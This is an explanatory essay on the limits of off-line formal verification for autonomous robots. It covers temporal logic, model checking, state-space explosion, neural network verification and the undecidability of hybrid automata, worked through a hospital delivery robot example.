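# The limits of off-line verification for strongly autonomous robots

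## What would it mean to certify a robot before it is switched on?

Off-line verification checks a robot's program, or a mathematical model of the robot, against its requirements before deployment. Industry routinely verifies hardware and software, and anyone deciding whether a robot may work near people would like to know whether it meets those requirements before it first moves. How much they can know that early depends on the robot, its surroundings, and what a successful check establishes.

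### Verification, validation and certification

NASA's systems engineering handbook distinguishes verification from validation by their objectives. Verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, through test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation shows that the product does its intended job in its intended environment. A delivery robot can pass verification and fail validation. For example, a robot whose requirements forbid it to touch anyone could comply by freezing in a doorway whenever people are near, even if it blocks an emergency trolley.

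Certification is a responsible body's acceptance, on stated evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines whether the system conforms to the regulations. A proof can be part of the evidence, but it cannot settle how much risk a hospital should accept. Fisher and colleagues also judged that nobody could yet turn the written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check, and that most standards barely addressed autonomy or uncertainty. Before off-line verification can begin, someone has to define "safe" precisely enough for a machine to test.

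### Testing and proof

People usually gain confidence in a machine by testing it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, compare testing with simulation and formal proof. A test runs a real robot in a room with particular settings, such as a top speed of 2 m/s. Simulation replaces the room with a model, which makes thousands of trials practical but less realistic. Both methods give evidence about the scenarios tried. A formal proof treats the top speed as a symbol, V, and covers every speed from zero to V, for every value of V, in one argument.

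The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", a remark quoted in the survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025). Showing by testing that accidents are rare also takes a very long time. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle required to have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. A million hours is 114 years of non-stop operation for one vehicle. Collecting enough hours on the road would mean operating an unverified system until the data was complete. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) concluded that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots.

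Proof has the opposite weakness to the one Dijkstra complained of in testing. It relies on a description of the brakes and the floor, whereas a test uses the real ones. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, a proof cannot show whether that description is realistic.

Evidence also differs by when it is gathered. Run-time verification checks a robot's actual behaviour against a requirement or an assumption while the robot operates. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) describes it as a lightweight but rigorous method that gives precise information about what the system did, though with limited coverage. Before deployment, a tool can in principle examine all the executions of a model. During operation it can examine only the current one, and any problem it finds has already begun.

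### What makes a robot strongly autonomous

Leahy and colleagues find no universal agreement on what autonomy is, but some consensus on its characteristics: the system makes its own decisions to reach a goal, humans intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. On this account, an arm in an assembly plant is automated rather than autonomous, even if its software is clever, because its designers control the conditions it can encounter and so can predict its decisions. The cage around such an arm protects workers and, by keeping people out, also ensures that a proof of the arm's safety can correctly assume no person is within reach.

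A strongly autonomous robot chooses its own actions in surroundings that its designers did not fully describe. This autonomy has little to do with intelligence: for verification purposes, a fairly simple machine in a crowded corridor can be more autonomous than a sophisticated one in a sealed cell.

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) cites an older scale by Sheridan and Verplank with ten levels of automation, the last of which needs no human supervision. Fisher and colleagues use seven levels, roughly following SAE International's standard for road vehicles. At the lowest level, the operator is responsible for every task. In the middle, the machine is in full control, but a person must watch it and be ready to step in at once. At a slightly higher level, that person may look away but must still respond to a request. At the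 highest level, no task ever requires a human. They also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, which is how much the machine does by itself. A vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids furniture has less scope than one that also plans its cleaning around the household's day. Designers often limit the scope to achieve a higher level of autonomy.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that no scale of autonomy has been universally adopted, and that levels defined for one environment may not map clearly onto another. For verification, the practical difference is that a supervised robot can rely on a person to deal with whatever its designers left out, while an unsupervised robot has only its program.

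### A hospital delivery robot

One example is a robot that carries medicines and samples between hospital wards. It travels at 1.5 m/s (a brisk walking pace), reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 1 m/s². It must never touch a person while it is moving.

The numbers are round and describe no particular product, but the setting is real. The Robot Report put the deployment of Moxi, a delivery robot made by the US company Diligent Robotics, at more than 25 American hospitals in 2026. The requirement is also real, and roboticists call it passive safety. A robot still meets this requirement if a hurrying nurse walks into it after it has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues note a drawback of passive safety, that the robot may stop in a place where a collision is then unavoidable. They also prove a stricter version, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop as well.

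### States, runs and requirements

To prove anything about this robot, an engineer first needs a mathematical model of it, usually a transition system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines a transition system by a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that specifies which states each action can lead to from a given state, a set of initial states, and labels that record which basic statements are true in each state.

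A state is one complete configuration of the model at one moment. For the delivery robot, it might be "in corridor B, moving at 1.5 m/s, drawer locked, person 5 m ahead". The state space is the set of all states that the robot and its modelled surroundings can be in. The model must allow one action to lead to several possible next states, because the robot can choose to brake but cannot choose whether the person steps left or right. A run is a sequence of states, often infinite, that begins in an initial state and follows the transition relation at every step.

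Requirements then become statements about runs. Engineers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. Its basic operators each correspond to a kind of sentence that a hospital might put in a specification:

- **Always** (written □p): p is true in every state of the run. "It is always the case that, if the robot is moving, it is touching nobody."
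- **Eventually** (◇p): p is true in at least one state, now or later. "The robot eventually reaches the pharmacy."
- **Until** (p U q): q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that. "The drawer stays locked until a nurse presents a badge."

Operators combine. □(call → ◇arrival) means that whenever a ward calls, the robot eventually arrives, however many times the ward calls.

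The first example in the list is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up in finite time, so a log that ends at the moment of contact is enough to prove it, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. The second is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the exact condition, which is that every finite record of behaviour can be extended into an infinite one that satisfies the property. No finite observation can therefore refute a liveness property. For example, a robot that has stood outside the pharmacy for an hour may still go in. Adding a deadline, as in "the robot reaches the pharmacy within ten minutes", turns the requirement into a safety property, because a failure can be observed once the ten minutes have passed.

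The drawer requirement combines a safety property (the drawer never opens before a badge appears) with a liveness property (a badge eventually appears). Every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, by a theorem that Tripakis credits to Alpern and Schneider, among others. The distinction matters for evidence because a device that watches a robot can detect a violation of a safety property but never a violation of a liveness property as such.

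A transition system satisfies a requirement when every one of its runs does. A single bad run, even among billions, shows that the system fails the requirement, and the engineer can study the exact sequence of events that led to the failure.

### The condition attached to every off-line result

An off-line result has the form of a conditional: if the environment behaves as modelled, then every run satisfies the requirement. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes it as

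A → [α*] S

Here A stands for the assumptions about the starting state, such as "the robot starts at rest", and α for one round of the model, in which the robot decides and then everything moves. The star means any number of repetitions, the square brackets mean "after every possible run of", and S is the safety requirement. Other assumptions are less visible because they are built into α, which contains the environment model, the formal description of the surroundings on which the proof rests.

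The passive-safety theorem of Mitsch and colleagues has this shape. Its environment model lets people and other obstacles move in any direction and change their minds at will, subject to one limit: none of them ever exceeds a known speed V. The robot may always brake, but it may drive on only while its distance to every obstacle exceeds a certain bound. For a robot already at its cruising speed, the bound comes to

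v²/2b + tv + V(t + v/b)

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate and t its reaction time. The first term is the braking distance and the second is the distance that the robot covers before it reacts. The last is how far a person can walk towards it in the meantime.

The hospital robot travels 0.3 m while reacting and 1.125 m while braking, so it needs 1.425 m and 1.7 s to stop. If nobody in the building moves faster than 1.5 m/s, a person can cover another 2.55 m in that time, so the robot must begin to react before the gap falls below 3.975 m. With this rule, the theorem holds for every run of the model, including the infinitely many that no tester would try.

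If someone runs down the corridor at 3 m/s and the robot sees them at 4 m, it does exactly what the rule requires, but the two meet a little under a second later with the robot still moving at about 0.75 m/s. The theorem is still true, but its condition no longer holds, so it implies nothing about the robot.

Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, worked through nearly the same case, with a simulated service robot making deliveries among moving obstacles. They checked all the executions of their model off-line and found that the requirement held as long as the top speed the robot assumed for obstacles was at least their real top speed. When the robot assumed a limit of 0.2, in the units of their example, it was safe if the real limit was 0.15 but braked too late if it was 0.25. *Overview of Logical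 Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the general point that a safety proof covers the physical machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

### What researchers actually use

Most published work on verifying autonomous robots is still off-line. Azaiez and colleagues narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that applied formal methods to mobile robots. Of these, 130 used model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks a model against a requirement written in logic. Run-time verification appeared in 24 papers, and theorem proving, the method behind the passive-safety result above, appeared in 18. By another count, 31 papers combined different methods, and the categories overlap.

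The search terms named model checking, run-time verification and theorem proving, so the survey does not compare these with methods that were not named. The choice of terms is less likely to explain the gap between 130 and 24, since both methods were included. Publications on run-time verification did grow substantially from 2013. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that the technique needed time to mature and became more valuable as robots moved into harder environments. All these figures describe what researchers publish, which is different from what certifiers accept.

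A complete off-line guarantee for a strongly autonomous robot faces three obstacles. Each component that engineers add to the model multiplies the size of the state space, which soon becomes too large for any computer to check. Some classes of yes-or-no questions about systems and their requirements are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every case correctly. The robot will also meet unframed situations, which its environment model does not describe.

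## Why can a computer not simply check every state the robot can reach?

A computer can check every reachable state of a small model, and model checkers do this. Realistic robots have too many states for them to check, a problem that computer scientists call state-space explosion.

### How a model checker works

The classic algorithm dates from 1986. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, wrote requirements in computation tree logic (CTL). CTL is a branching-time logic, which means that its formulas talk about all the futures that could follow from a state. Each temporal operator carries an A ("on every path from here") or an E ("on some path from here"). The hospital's rule that every call eventually brings the robot becomes

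AG(call → AF arrival)

where G stands for always and F for eventually. The algorithm labels every state with the parts of the formula that are true there, and starts with the shortest parts:

1. It marks the states in which a ward is calling and the states in which the robot has arrived.
2. For "AF arrival", it searches forward from each state. A state earns this mark if the robot has arrived there, or if all the states that can come next have the mark. If the search runs into a state already on its current path, the robot could go round that loop for ever without arriving, so the state stays unmarked.
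3. It marks "call → AF arrival" wherever no ward is calling or the state already has the mark from step 2.
4. For AG, it works backwards from every state that lacks the step 3 mark. The requirement fails in any state from which the robot can reach one of these. If the initial state is not among the failures, the requirement holds.

If the model allows a fire door to stay shut indefinitely, Step 2 finds a loop in which the robot waits at the door, and the tool prints the path into that loop as a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues had the same problem with a communication protocol with 251 states. Its delivery requirement failed at first because the channel could lose a message every time the sender repeated it. The requirement passed once they excluded such runs with a fairness condition, which requires certain events to keep happening. The hospital's engineers could likewise assume that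 the door always opens eventually, but the proof would then depend on that assumption.

### What the check costs

Each stage of the algorithm handles every state and every transition a fixed number of times. The running time is therefore proportional to

length of formula × (number of states + number of transitions)

so doubling the size of the model only doubles the work. Clarke and colleagues could check several hundred states in seconds, and expected their method to be useful up to a few thousand.

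The operators □, ◇ and U, defined earlier for single runs, belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). The standard LTL method translates the negation of the requirement into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement. It then pairs every state of the robot's model with every state of the automaton and looks for a run that both allow. The time this takes is again linear in the size of the model, but the number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) note in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases* that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The complete problems are the hardest in that class, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the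 worst case.

In practice, the formula is rarely the problem, because most requirements are short. *Task Scheduling and Execution for Long-Term Autonomy* (Hawes and Parker, 2016) works through a probabilistic version of this construction for a robot on a 3 × 2 grid that must avoid a hazard and keep returning to a goal. The automaton has three states, so the combined model has at most eighteen.

Engineers describe each component separately (the robot, a door, a pedestrian), and the verification tool combines them into one model. One more door adds a few lines to the description but doubles the number of states. When the input is this compact description, even CTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (1999), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*, gave an algorithm that generates states only when it needs them and uses space polynomial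 in the size of the description. The search can still take a long time, because the algorithm may have to pass through exponentially many states.

Engineers also cannot count on more processors to solve the problem. According to *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential*, CTL model checking is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that parallel machines cannot, in general, speed up these problems dramatically.

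### Counting the hospital robot's states

A coarse model of the delivery robot might contain the following parts.

| Part of the model | Possible values | Running total of states |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a 100 × 100 grid | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heading | 8 | 80,000 |
| Speed | 10 | 800,000 |
| Battery level | 10 | 8,000,000 |
| Five doors, each open or shut | 32 | 256,000,000 |
| Stage of the delivery task | 20 | 5,120,000,000 |

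A computer that checked a billion states a second would finish in about five seconds. But this model leaves out people, and the robot's main requirement is about them. A pedestrian with a position and a heading has 80,000 possible states, so adding three pedestrians multiplies the total by 80,000³, to about 2.6 × 10²⁴ states. The same computer would need about 80 million years to check them all, and storing one bit for each state would take about 330 million petabytes.

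Faster hardware and small optimizations hardly help. A machine a million times faster would still take about 80 years, and treating the three pedestrians as interchangeable divides the work by six at most. But halving the width of the grid squares gives each of the four moving bodies four times as many positions, which multiplies the number of states by 256.

### Robots that researchers have checked

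Published results show the same growth. In *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Gu (2022) used a model checker to find plans for autonomous vehicles such as those used in quarries. Each plan had to complete three tasks at three locations, however long each action took within its permitted range. With two vehicles, the tool explored 775 states in 5 milliseconds. With four, it explored 764,001 in 18.1 seconds, and with five, 33,312,229 in 53.8 minutes. With six, it ran out of memory. The memory limit was only 2 GB, but the fifth vehicle multiplied the number of states by 44, so 64 times the memory would probably be enough for just one more vehicle.

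Ingrand (2024), in *Proskill*, verified the mission program of a real drone that takes off, surveys an area with a camera and lands. The tool needed 112 hours and 17 minutes on one processor to build the state space. The state space had 23,154,942,608 transitions and 1,545,614,784 classes, each of which groups states that differ only in timing. The check showed, for example, that the mission could overrun its time limit because the program waits indefinitely for a valid position estimate.

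The drone's model has no map, and it records the quality of the position estimate only as valid, coarse or invalid, and the battery only as good, low or critical. Ingrand had a separate formal model of the software that localises and steers the drone, but thought that verifying the two together was unlikely to work because each model already had almost too many states to check. A billion states a second is also a generous assumption, since the drone's checker averaged about 3,800 classes a second. At that rate, checking the hospital robot would take more than two weeks, even in an empty building.

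### Avoiding the full list of states

Symbolic model checking handles sets of states instead of individual ones. The phrase "door 3 is shut" describes 2.56 billion states of the pedestrian-free hospital model. To check a safety property, the tool starts with the set of bad states, adds every state that can lead into it in one step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The result is called a fixed point. Kupferman and Vardi (2005), in *From Linear Time to Branching Time*, credit this approach with making it possible to verify large systems. Symbolic tools have handled hardware designs of more than 10²⁰ states since 1990.

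The gain depends on finding a compact description of every set of states that comes up. Circuits with a regular layout often allow one, but arithmetic such as multiplying large numbers can make the descriptions themselves explode in size. The planning tool that failed at six vehicles already treated time symbolically, and Gu concluded that this relieves the explosion only to some extent.

Partial-order reduction also saves work, by not checking events in every possible order when the order makes no difference to the requirement. If five doors close independently, they can do so in 120 orders and pass through 32 combinations of open and shut. With the reduction, the computer can check a single order, which passes through only six combinations. Godefroid and Wolper developed an early method of this kind in *A Partial Approach to Model Checking*. The reduction stops helping when the order matters,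 as it often does among moving machines. In the quarry, several vehicles may head for a place that only one can occupy, and what happens next depends on which arrives first. The same is true when a nurse and a robot approach the same doorway.

Abstraction merges states whose differences may not matter to the requirement. To prove that the robot never touches anyone while moving, an engineer could replace the three pedestrians with the distance to the nearest person, divided into four bands from "touching" to "far". The model then has about 20 billion states, which the imaginary computer could check in about 20 seconds. The proof carries over to the original model if the abstract model allows everything the original allows. The abstract model may also allow more, which can cause false alarms. If the bands are wide, for example, it may let a person cross a whole band in one step, which is impossible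 in the original model.

Refinement deals with false alarms automatically. The tool replays each abstract counterexample in the detailed model. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real; otherwise the tool splits the merged states that caused the false alarm and checks again. With forty bands instead of four, the hospital model would have about 2 × 10¹¹ states and take under four minutes to check. Refinement always ends in a finite model, but in the worst case it splits every merged state, and the check would again take 80 million years.

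Gu used a proven abstraction to check a collision-avoidance algorithm for vehicles whose exact motion model is undecidable. The abstraction replaces continuous movement with positions sampled at intervals short enough that no obstacle can move further than a known margin between samples. The check found two situations in which a collision was inevitable. After repairs, the algorithm passed with one moving obstacle, and the verification took seconds or minutes.

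Simplifying a model without such a proof is riskier. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models an experiment in which a small robot tried to keep two others, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. The model shrinks the arena to a 5 × 5 grid to make the number of states finite. In the physical experiment, the robot saved at least one "human" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the grid model, one "human" never fell and the other fell with about 72% probability. The grid robot could reach any square in one step, and the model omitted the small differences in starting time that had decided the outcomes of the physical runs.

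Crude models can still be good at finding bugs. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field tests. They suggest that simple formal models might do similarly well. This supports using crude models to look for bugs, but not to conclude that there are none.

Compositional reasoning checks components one at a time and combines the results by logic. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give the example of two rescue robots, one that searches for survivors and one that lifts rubble. They check each robot alone, then add a statement about communication between the robots to derive a property of the pair. For four components with 80,000 states each, a tool has to cover 320,000 states if it checks them separately and 4.1 × 10¹⁹ if it checks them together. However,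 someone has to find assumptions about each component that are strong enough for the proof and still true of the component. An engineer can verify that a lift controller behaves as assumed, but has no guarantee that a hospital visitor will.

Statistical model checking gives a statistical answer instead of a logical proof, as Ingrand points out. The tool simulates random runs and counts how many satisfy the requirement. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the probability of success to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whether the model has a thousand states or 10²⁴. Rare failures require many more runs, since it takes about three million without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one run in a million fails. The model also needs a probability for everything that people might do, whereas an exhaustive check can allow every possible action without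 one.

### Verifying only the decision-maker

Many robots have layered software, in which a high-level component makes the important choices and conventional controllers carry them out. Fisher, Dennis and Webster avoid most of the state space by verifying the high-level component. In the hospital robot, this component might choose to take corridor B, while lower layers handle the steering. It receives a yes-or-no signal that someone is near rather than an exact distance such as 3.97 m, so its state space is discrete and fairly small.

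They write this component as a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. The model checker then runs the actual program in an unrestricted environment. Whenever the agent reads its sensors, the checker tries every combination of signals that could arrive, so nobody has to model how people or doors behave. A typical requirement has the form

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

meaning that if the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

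Using this method, Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved that whenever the agent in a simulated unmanned aircraft believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi. For a satellite, a failed proof revealed that a badly timed message could make the agent try to move to two places at once. Dennis and colleagues applied the same idea to the robot beside the hole, after the grid model had turned out to be so unlike the experiment. They gave the component that compares possible actions four abstract actions, each with any selection of four possible bad outcomes, and the checker covered all 65,536 combinations. It proved, for instance, that the component selects an action predicted to leave a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same.

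This proof no longer depends on an environment model, but it covers much less. It does not show that the agent's beliefs are true or that its actions have their intended effects. If the hospital robot's laser scanner misses a patient who has fallen to the floor, the agent may believe that the corridor is clear and drive into the patient, and the theorem would still hold. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge this limit. They want to distinguish a robot that causes danger unknowingly from one that does so deliberately, and they leave the accuracy of its beliefs to other methods. That distinction matters when investigators assign blame, but a hospital also needs evidence about the scanner's accuracy.

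If every combination of signals is allowed, twenty yes-or-no signals can arrive in more than a million combinations each time the agent reads them. Some combinations are physically impossible, and engineers must add assumptions to exclude them if they cause false alarms. Fisher told Muehlhauser in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* that the intention is to keep the agent as small as possible, because verifying a very large one is likely to be infeasible.

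### Learned controllers

Agent verification needs a component with readable rules, which a neural network does not have. One can still ask, as an exact mathematical question, whether any input in a given range makes the network's output unsafe. For the hospital robot, the inputs might be the distance and speed of the nearest person, and an unsafe output would be a command to accelerate when that person is closer than 2 m.

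Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). For a fixed on-off pattern, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find an unsafe input that produces the pattern, if one exists. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

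Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that network verification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and here the proposed solution is the pattern. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One can show that network verification is among them by building a network whose unsafe inputs are the solutions to a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete.

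The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and a solution must make every clause true. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. If s is the sum of the three terms in a clause, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Two more ReLU units per variable compute |x − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. The network adds up the values for all the clauses and variables, and the designer declares a total of m + n/2 unsafe. The total can reach this value only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so an unsafe input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

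This result describes the worst case, and practical tools do much better on many networks. They calculate bounds on each unit's input. Over a narrow range of network inputs, most units are always on or always off, so the tool only needs to split cases for the rest. In 2017, Katz's team verified properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Newer tools can prove that small changes to a particular image do not alter the output of networks with millions of parameters. But they can run out of time on much smaller networks if the range of inputs is wide. The number of units that need case splits predicts the difficulty better than the size of the network does.

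A robot's network makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects what the sensors detect next. A proof about a whole journey must therefore cover the network and the robot's motion together, and the bounds tend to loosen at every step. Cameras pose a harder problem, because engineers have no formula that picks out all images containing a nurse. Without one, they can prove that the output is stable around chosen pictures, but they cannot formally state the requirement that the robot brakes for every nurse it sees.

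The state explosion is a problem because of the amount of computation it requires. The labelling algorithm would eventually give the right answer for any finite model, and the complexity results show only that some models need a great deal of computation, not that a particular robot's model must. Designers have some control over how much is needed. If the software responds only to the nearest person, or if its layers exchange a few yes-or-no signals, a proof may take minutes where a direct search would take millions of years. Designers have less control over the robot's movement, since position and speed vary continuously and no finite list contains all their values.

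## What can be decided about software that steers a moving body?

An algorithm can answer every safety question about some kinds of moving system, even though position and speed take infinitely many values. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can do this for slightly more complex kinds, and the best-known decidable cases do not cover even ordinary driving and braking. Engineers can still prove that a particular robot is safe.

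### Driving and braking as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid system mixes discrete software steps with continuous physical motion. *Hybrid Automata* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1993) introduced the standard model of such a system, the hybrid automaton. It has a finite number of modes, such as driving and braking, and a set of real-valued variables. In each mode, differential equations give how fast each variable changes. A guard is a condition that the variables must meet before the automaton can switch modes, and a reset gives a variable a new value at the switch.

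For the delivery robot, let g be the gap to the nearest person, v the robot's speed and t the time since its software last checked the gap. Let w be the speed at which the person approaches. The value of w can be anything from −1.5 m/s (walking away) to 1.5 m/s and can change at any moment. A prime marks a rate of change.

| Mode | Differential equations | The robot may stay in this mode while | Guards and resets |
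|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | v′ = 0, g′ = −(v + w), t′ = 1 | t ≤ 0.2 | At a check, if g > 3.975, set t to 0 and keep driving; otherwise switch to Brake |
| Brake | v′ = −1, g′ = −(v + w) | v > 0 | At v = 0, the robot is at rest and the run ends |

A state is now a mode together with a value for each variable. The bad states are those in which the robot touches someone while moving (g ≤ 0 and v > 0). Reachability is the question of whether any run from a permitted starting state ever enters a bad state. It is central because every violation of a safety property happens after a finite time, so if the model records the history the requirement depends on, the property fails exactly when a run can reach a bad state. If the robot must arrive within ten minutes, for example, the bad states are those in which a clock reads more than ten minutes and the robot has not arrived.

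### Where the decidable cases end

Reachability is decidable for a class of automata if one algorithm stops with the right answer for every automaton in the class. In *A theory of timed automata*, Alur and Dill (1994) showed that reachability is decidable for timed automata, a large class in which every continuous variable is a clock. All clocks run at the same rate, the automaton can reset any of them to zero, and the guards compare clocks with constants.

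Suppose the robot's software has a door timer and compares it only with whole seconds up to three. The software cannot distinguish 1.2 s from 1.7 s, so the infinitely many readings fall into eight groups: exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3 seconds, the three intervals between them, and everything beyond 3. With several clocks, the groups must also be divided by which clock will reach its next whole second first. The number of groups is still finite, and all the states in a group allow the same sequences of events, so a tool can check the groups instead of the states. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) gives the general principle that a finite grouping of this kind guarantees that LTL model checking is decidable. Alur and Dill's procedure runs in polynomial space, although the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

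Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, extended the result to initialised rectangular automata. Here a variable can change at any rate within a fixed range, such as a battery that loses between 10% and 20% of its charge an hour. The class has two restrictions:

- **Rectangular:** the variables evolve independently, and guards never compare one variable with another.
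- **Initialised:** whenever the range of rates changes for a variable, the variable also receives a new value from a fixed interval.

Swapping a flat battery for a full one meets the second restriction, but plugging the robot into a charger does not, because charging continues from the battery's existing level. To decide reachability, Henzinger and colleagues track the lowest and highest possible values of each variable. This turns an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, which Alur and Dill's method can check.

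The delivery robot breaks both restrictions. The distance between the robot and the person changes at a rate that depends on another variable, the robot's speed. When the robot brakes, the distance continues from its current value instead of jumping to a preset one. Any moving body keeps its position when its controller changes mode, so the second restriction excludes most of what robots do.

Reachability can still be decidable outside this class, but Henzinger and colleagues showed that small extensions to a timed automaton can make it undecidable. One such extension is a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, such as a meter that counts a robot's driving hours since its last service. Earlier proofs had needed three stopwatches. A variable that switches between any two different rates has the same effect, as does comparing an ordinary clock with one that runs at a different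 speed.

### Counting with a trip meter

The undecidability proof shows that such an automaton can act as a computer. It uses a two-counter machine, which has a finite list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether the counter is zero. With suitable encoding, these machines can run any computer program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Suppose an automaton can imitate any given two-counter machine and enters a particular mode exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability could then tell whether any program halts, so by Turing's result no such algorithm exists.

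The automaton has only finitely many modes, so it has to store the counts in its continuous variables. Lecture slides from the Chennai Mathematical Institute give an encoding in which a clock reading of 2⁻ⁿ represents the count n, so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Adding one to the counter means halving the clock reading, subtracting one means doubling it, and the count is zero when the clock reads 1.

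Motion can do the doubling and halving. Imagine a robot that drives at either 1 or 2 m/s and has a trip meter that it can reset to zero. Time passes in rounds of one second. At the start of a round, clock x reads ⅛, which represents the count 3. The robot subtracts one in two rounds:

1. Clock x reaches 1 after ⅞ s, so exactly ⅛ s of the round is left. The robot resets its trip meter at that moment and drives at 2 m/s until the round ends. The meter now shows ¼ m.
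2. In the next round, the robot drives at 1 m/s and does not reset the meter. The meter reaches 1 m after ¾ s, so ¼ s is left. The robot resets clock x at that moment, and the clock reads ¼ when the round ends. The count is now 2.

To add one to the original count, the robot swaps the speeds. It drives at 1 m/s for the last ⅛ s of the first round, which puts ⅛ m on the meter. It then drives at 2 m/s for 15/16 s, until the meter reaches 2 m, and the clock reads 1/16 at the end of the round. The clock for the other counter resets to zero whenever it reaches 1, so it has the same reading at the end of every round.

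The method works because the meter keeps its reading when the robot changes speed. The initialisation restriction forbids keeping the reading in this way. Henzinger and colleagues showed that five clocks and one two-rate variable like this meter are enough to simulate any two-counter machine.

### Does the argument need infinite precision?

No real trip meter could count this way for long. A count of 10 corresponds to about 1 mm, and a count of 100 to about 8 × 10⁻³¹ m, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. One might therefore object that the undecidability comes from an unrealistic assumption of perfect precision, and later results partly support this objection.

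In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001), Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani proved that reachability is decidable for robust hybrid systems, meaning those in which sufficiently small disturbances do not change which states can be reached. The algorithm can be pictured as two searches running in parallel. One looks for an exact run into a bad state, while the other tries smaller and smaller disturbances until it finds one under which the system still avoids every bad state. In a bounded space, a disturbance of fixed size makes nearby positions indistinguishable, so the second search has only finitely many cells to examine. If the system is robust, one of the searches succeeds.

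If a safe system is not robust, both searches may run forever. Suppose the delivery robot begins to react at exactly 3.975 m while someone walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. The two touch just as the robot stops, so it meets its requirement, but any extra delay would violate that requirement. A robot that reacts 10 cm earlier is also safe under small disturbances.

A fragile system is safe when undisturbed but unsafe under any disturbance, however small. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a system is fragile. An algorithm that could do this would answer "safe" for the fragile systems and use the two searches for the rest. It would then decide reachability for the whole class, which is impossible.

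Decidability also depends on the kind of imprecision in the model. In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin found that reachability for rectangular automata remains undecidable even when the automata cannot distinguish sufficiently similar runs. Their definition lets the tolerance vary from run to run, with no fixed minimum, so a longer computation can rely on finer distinctions.

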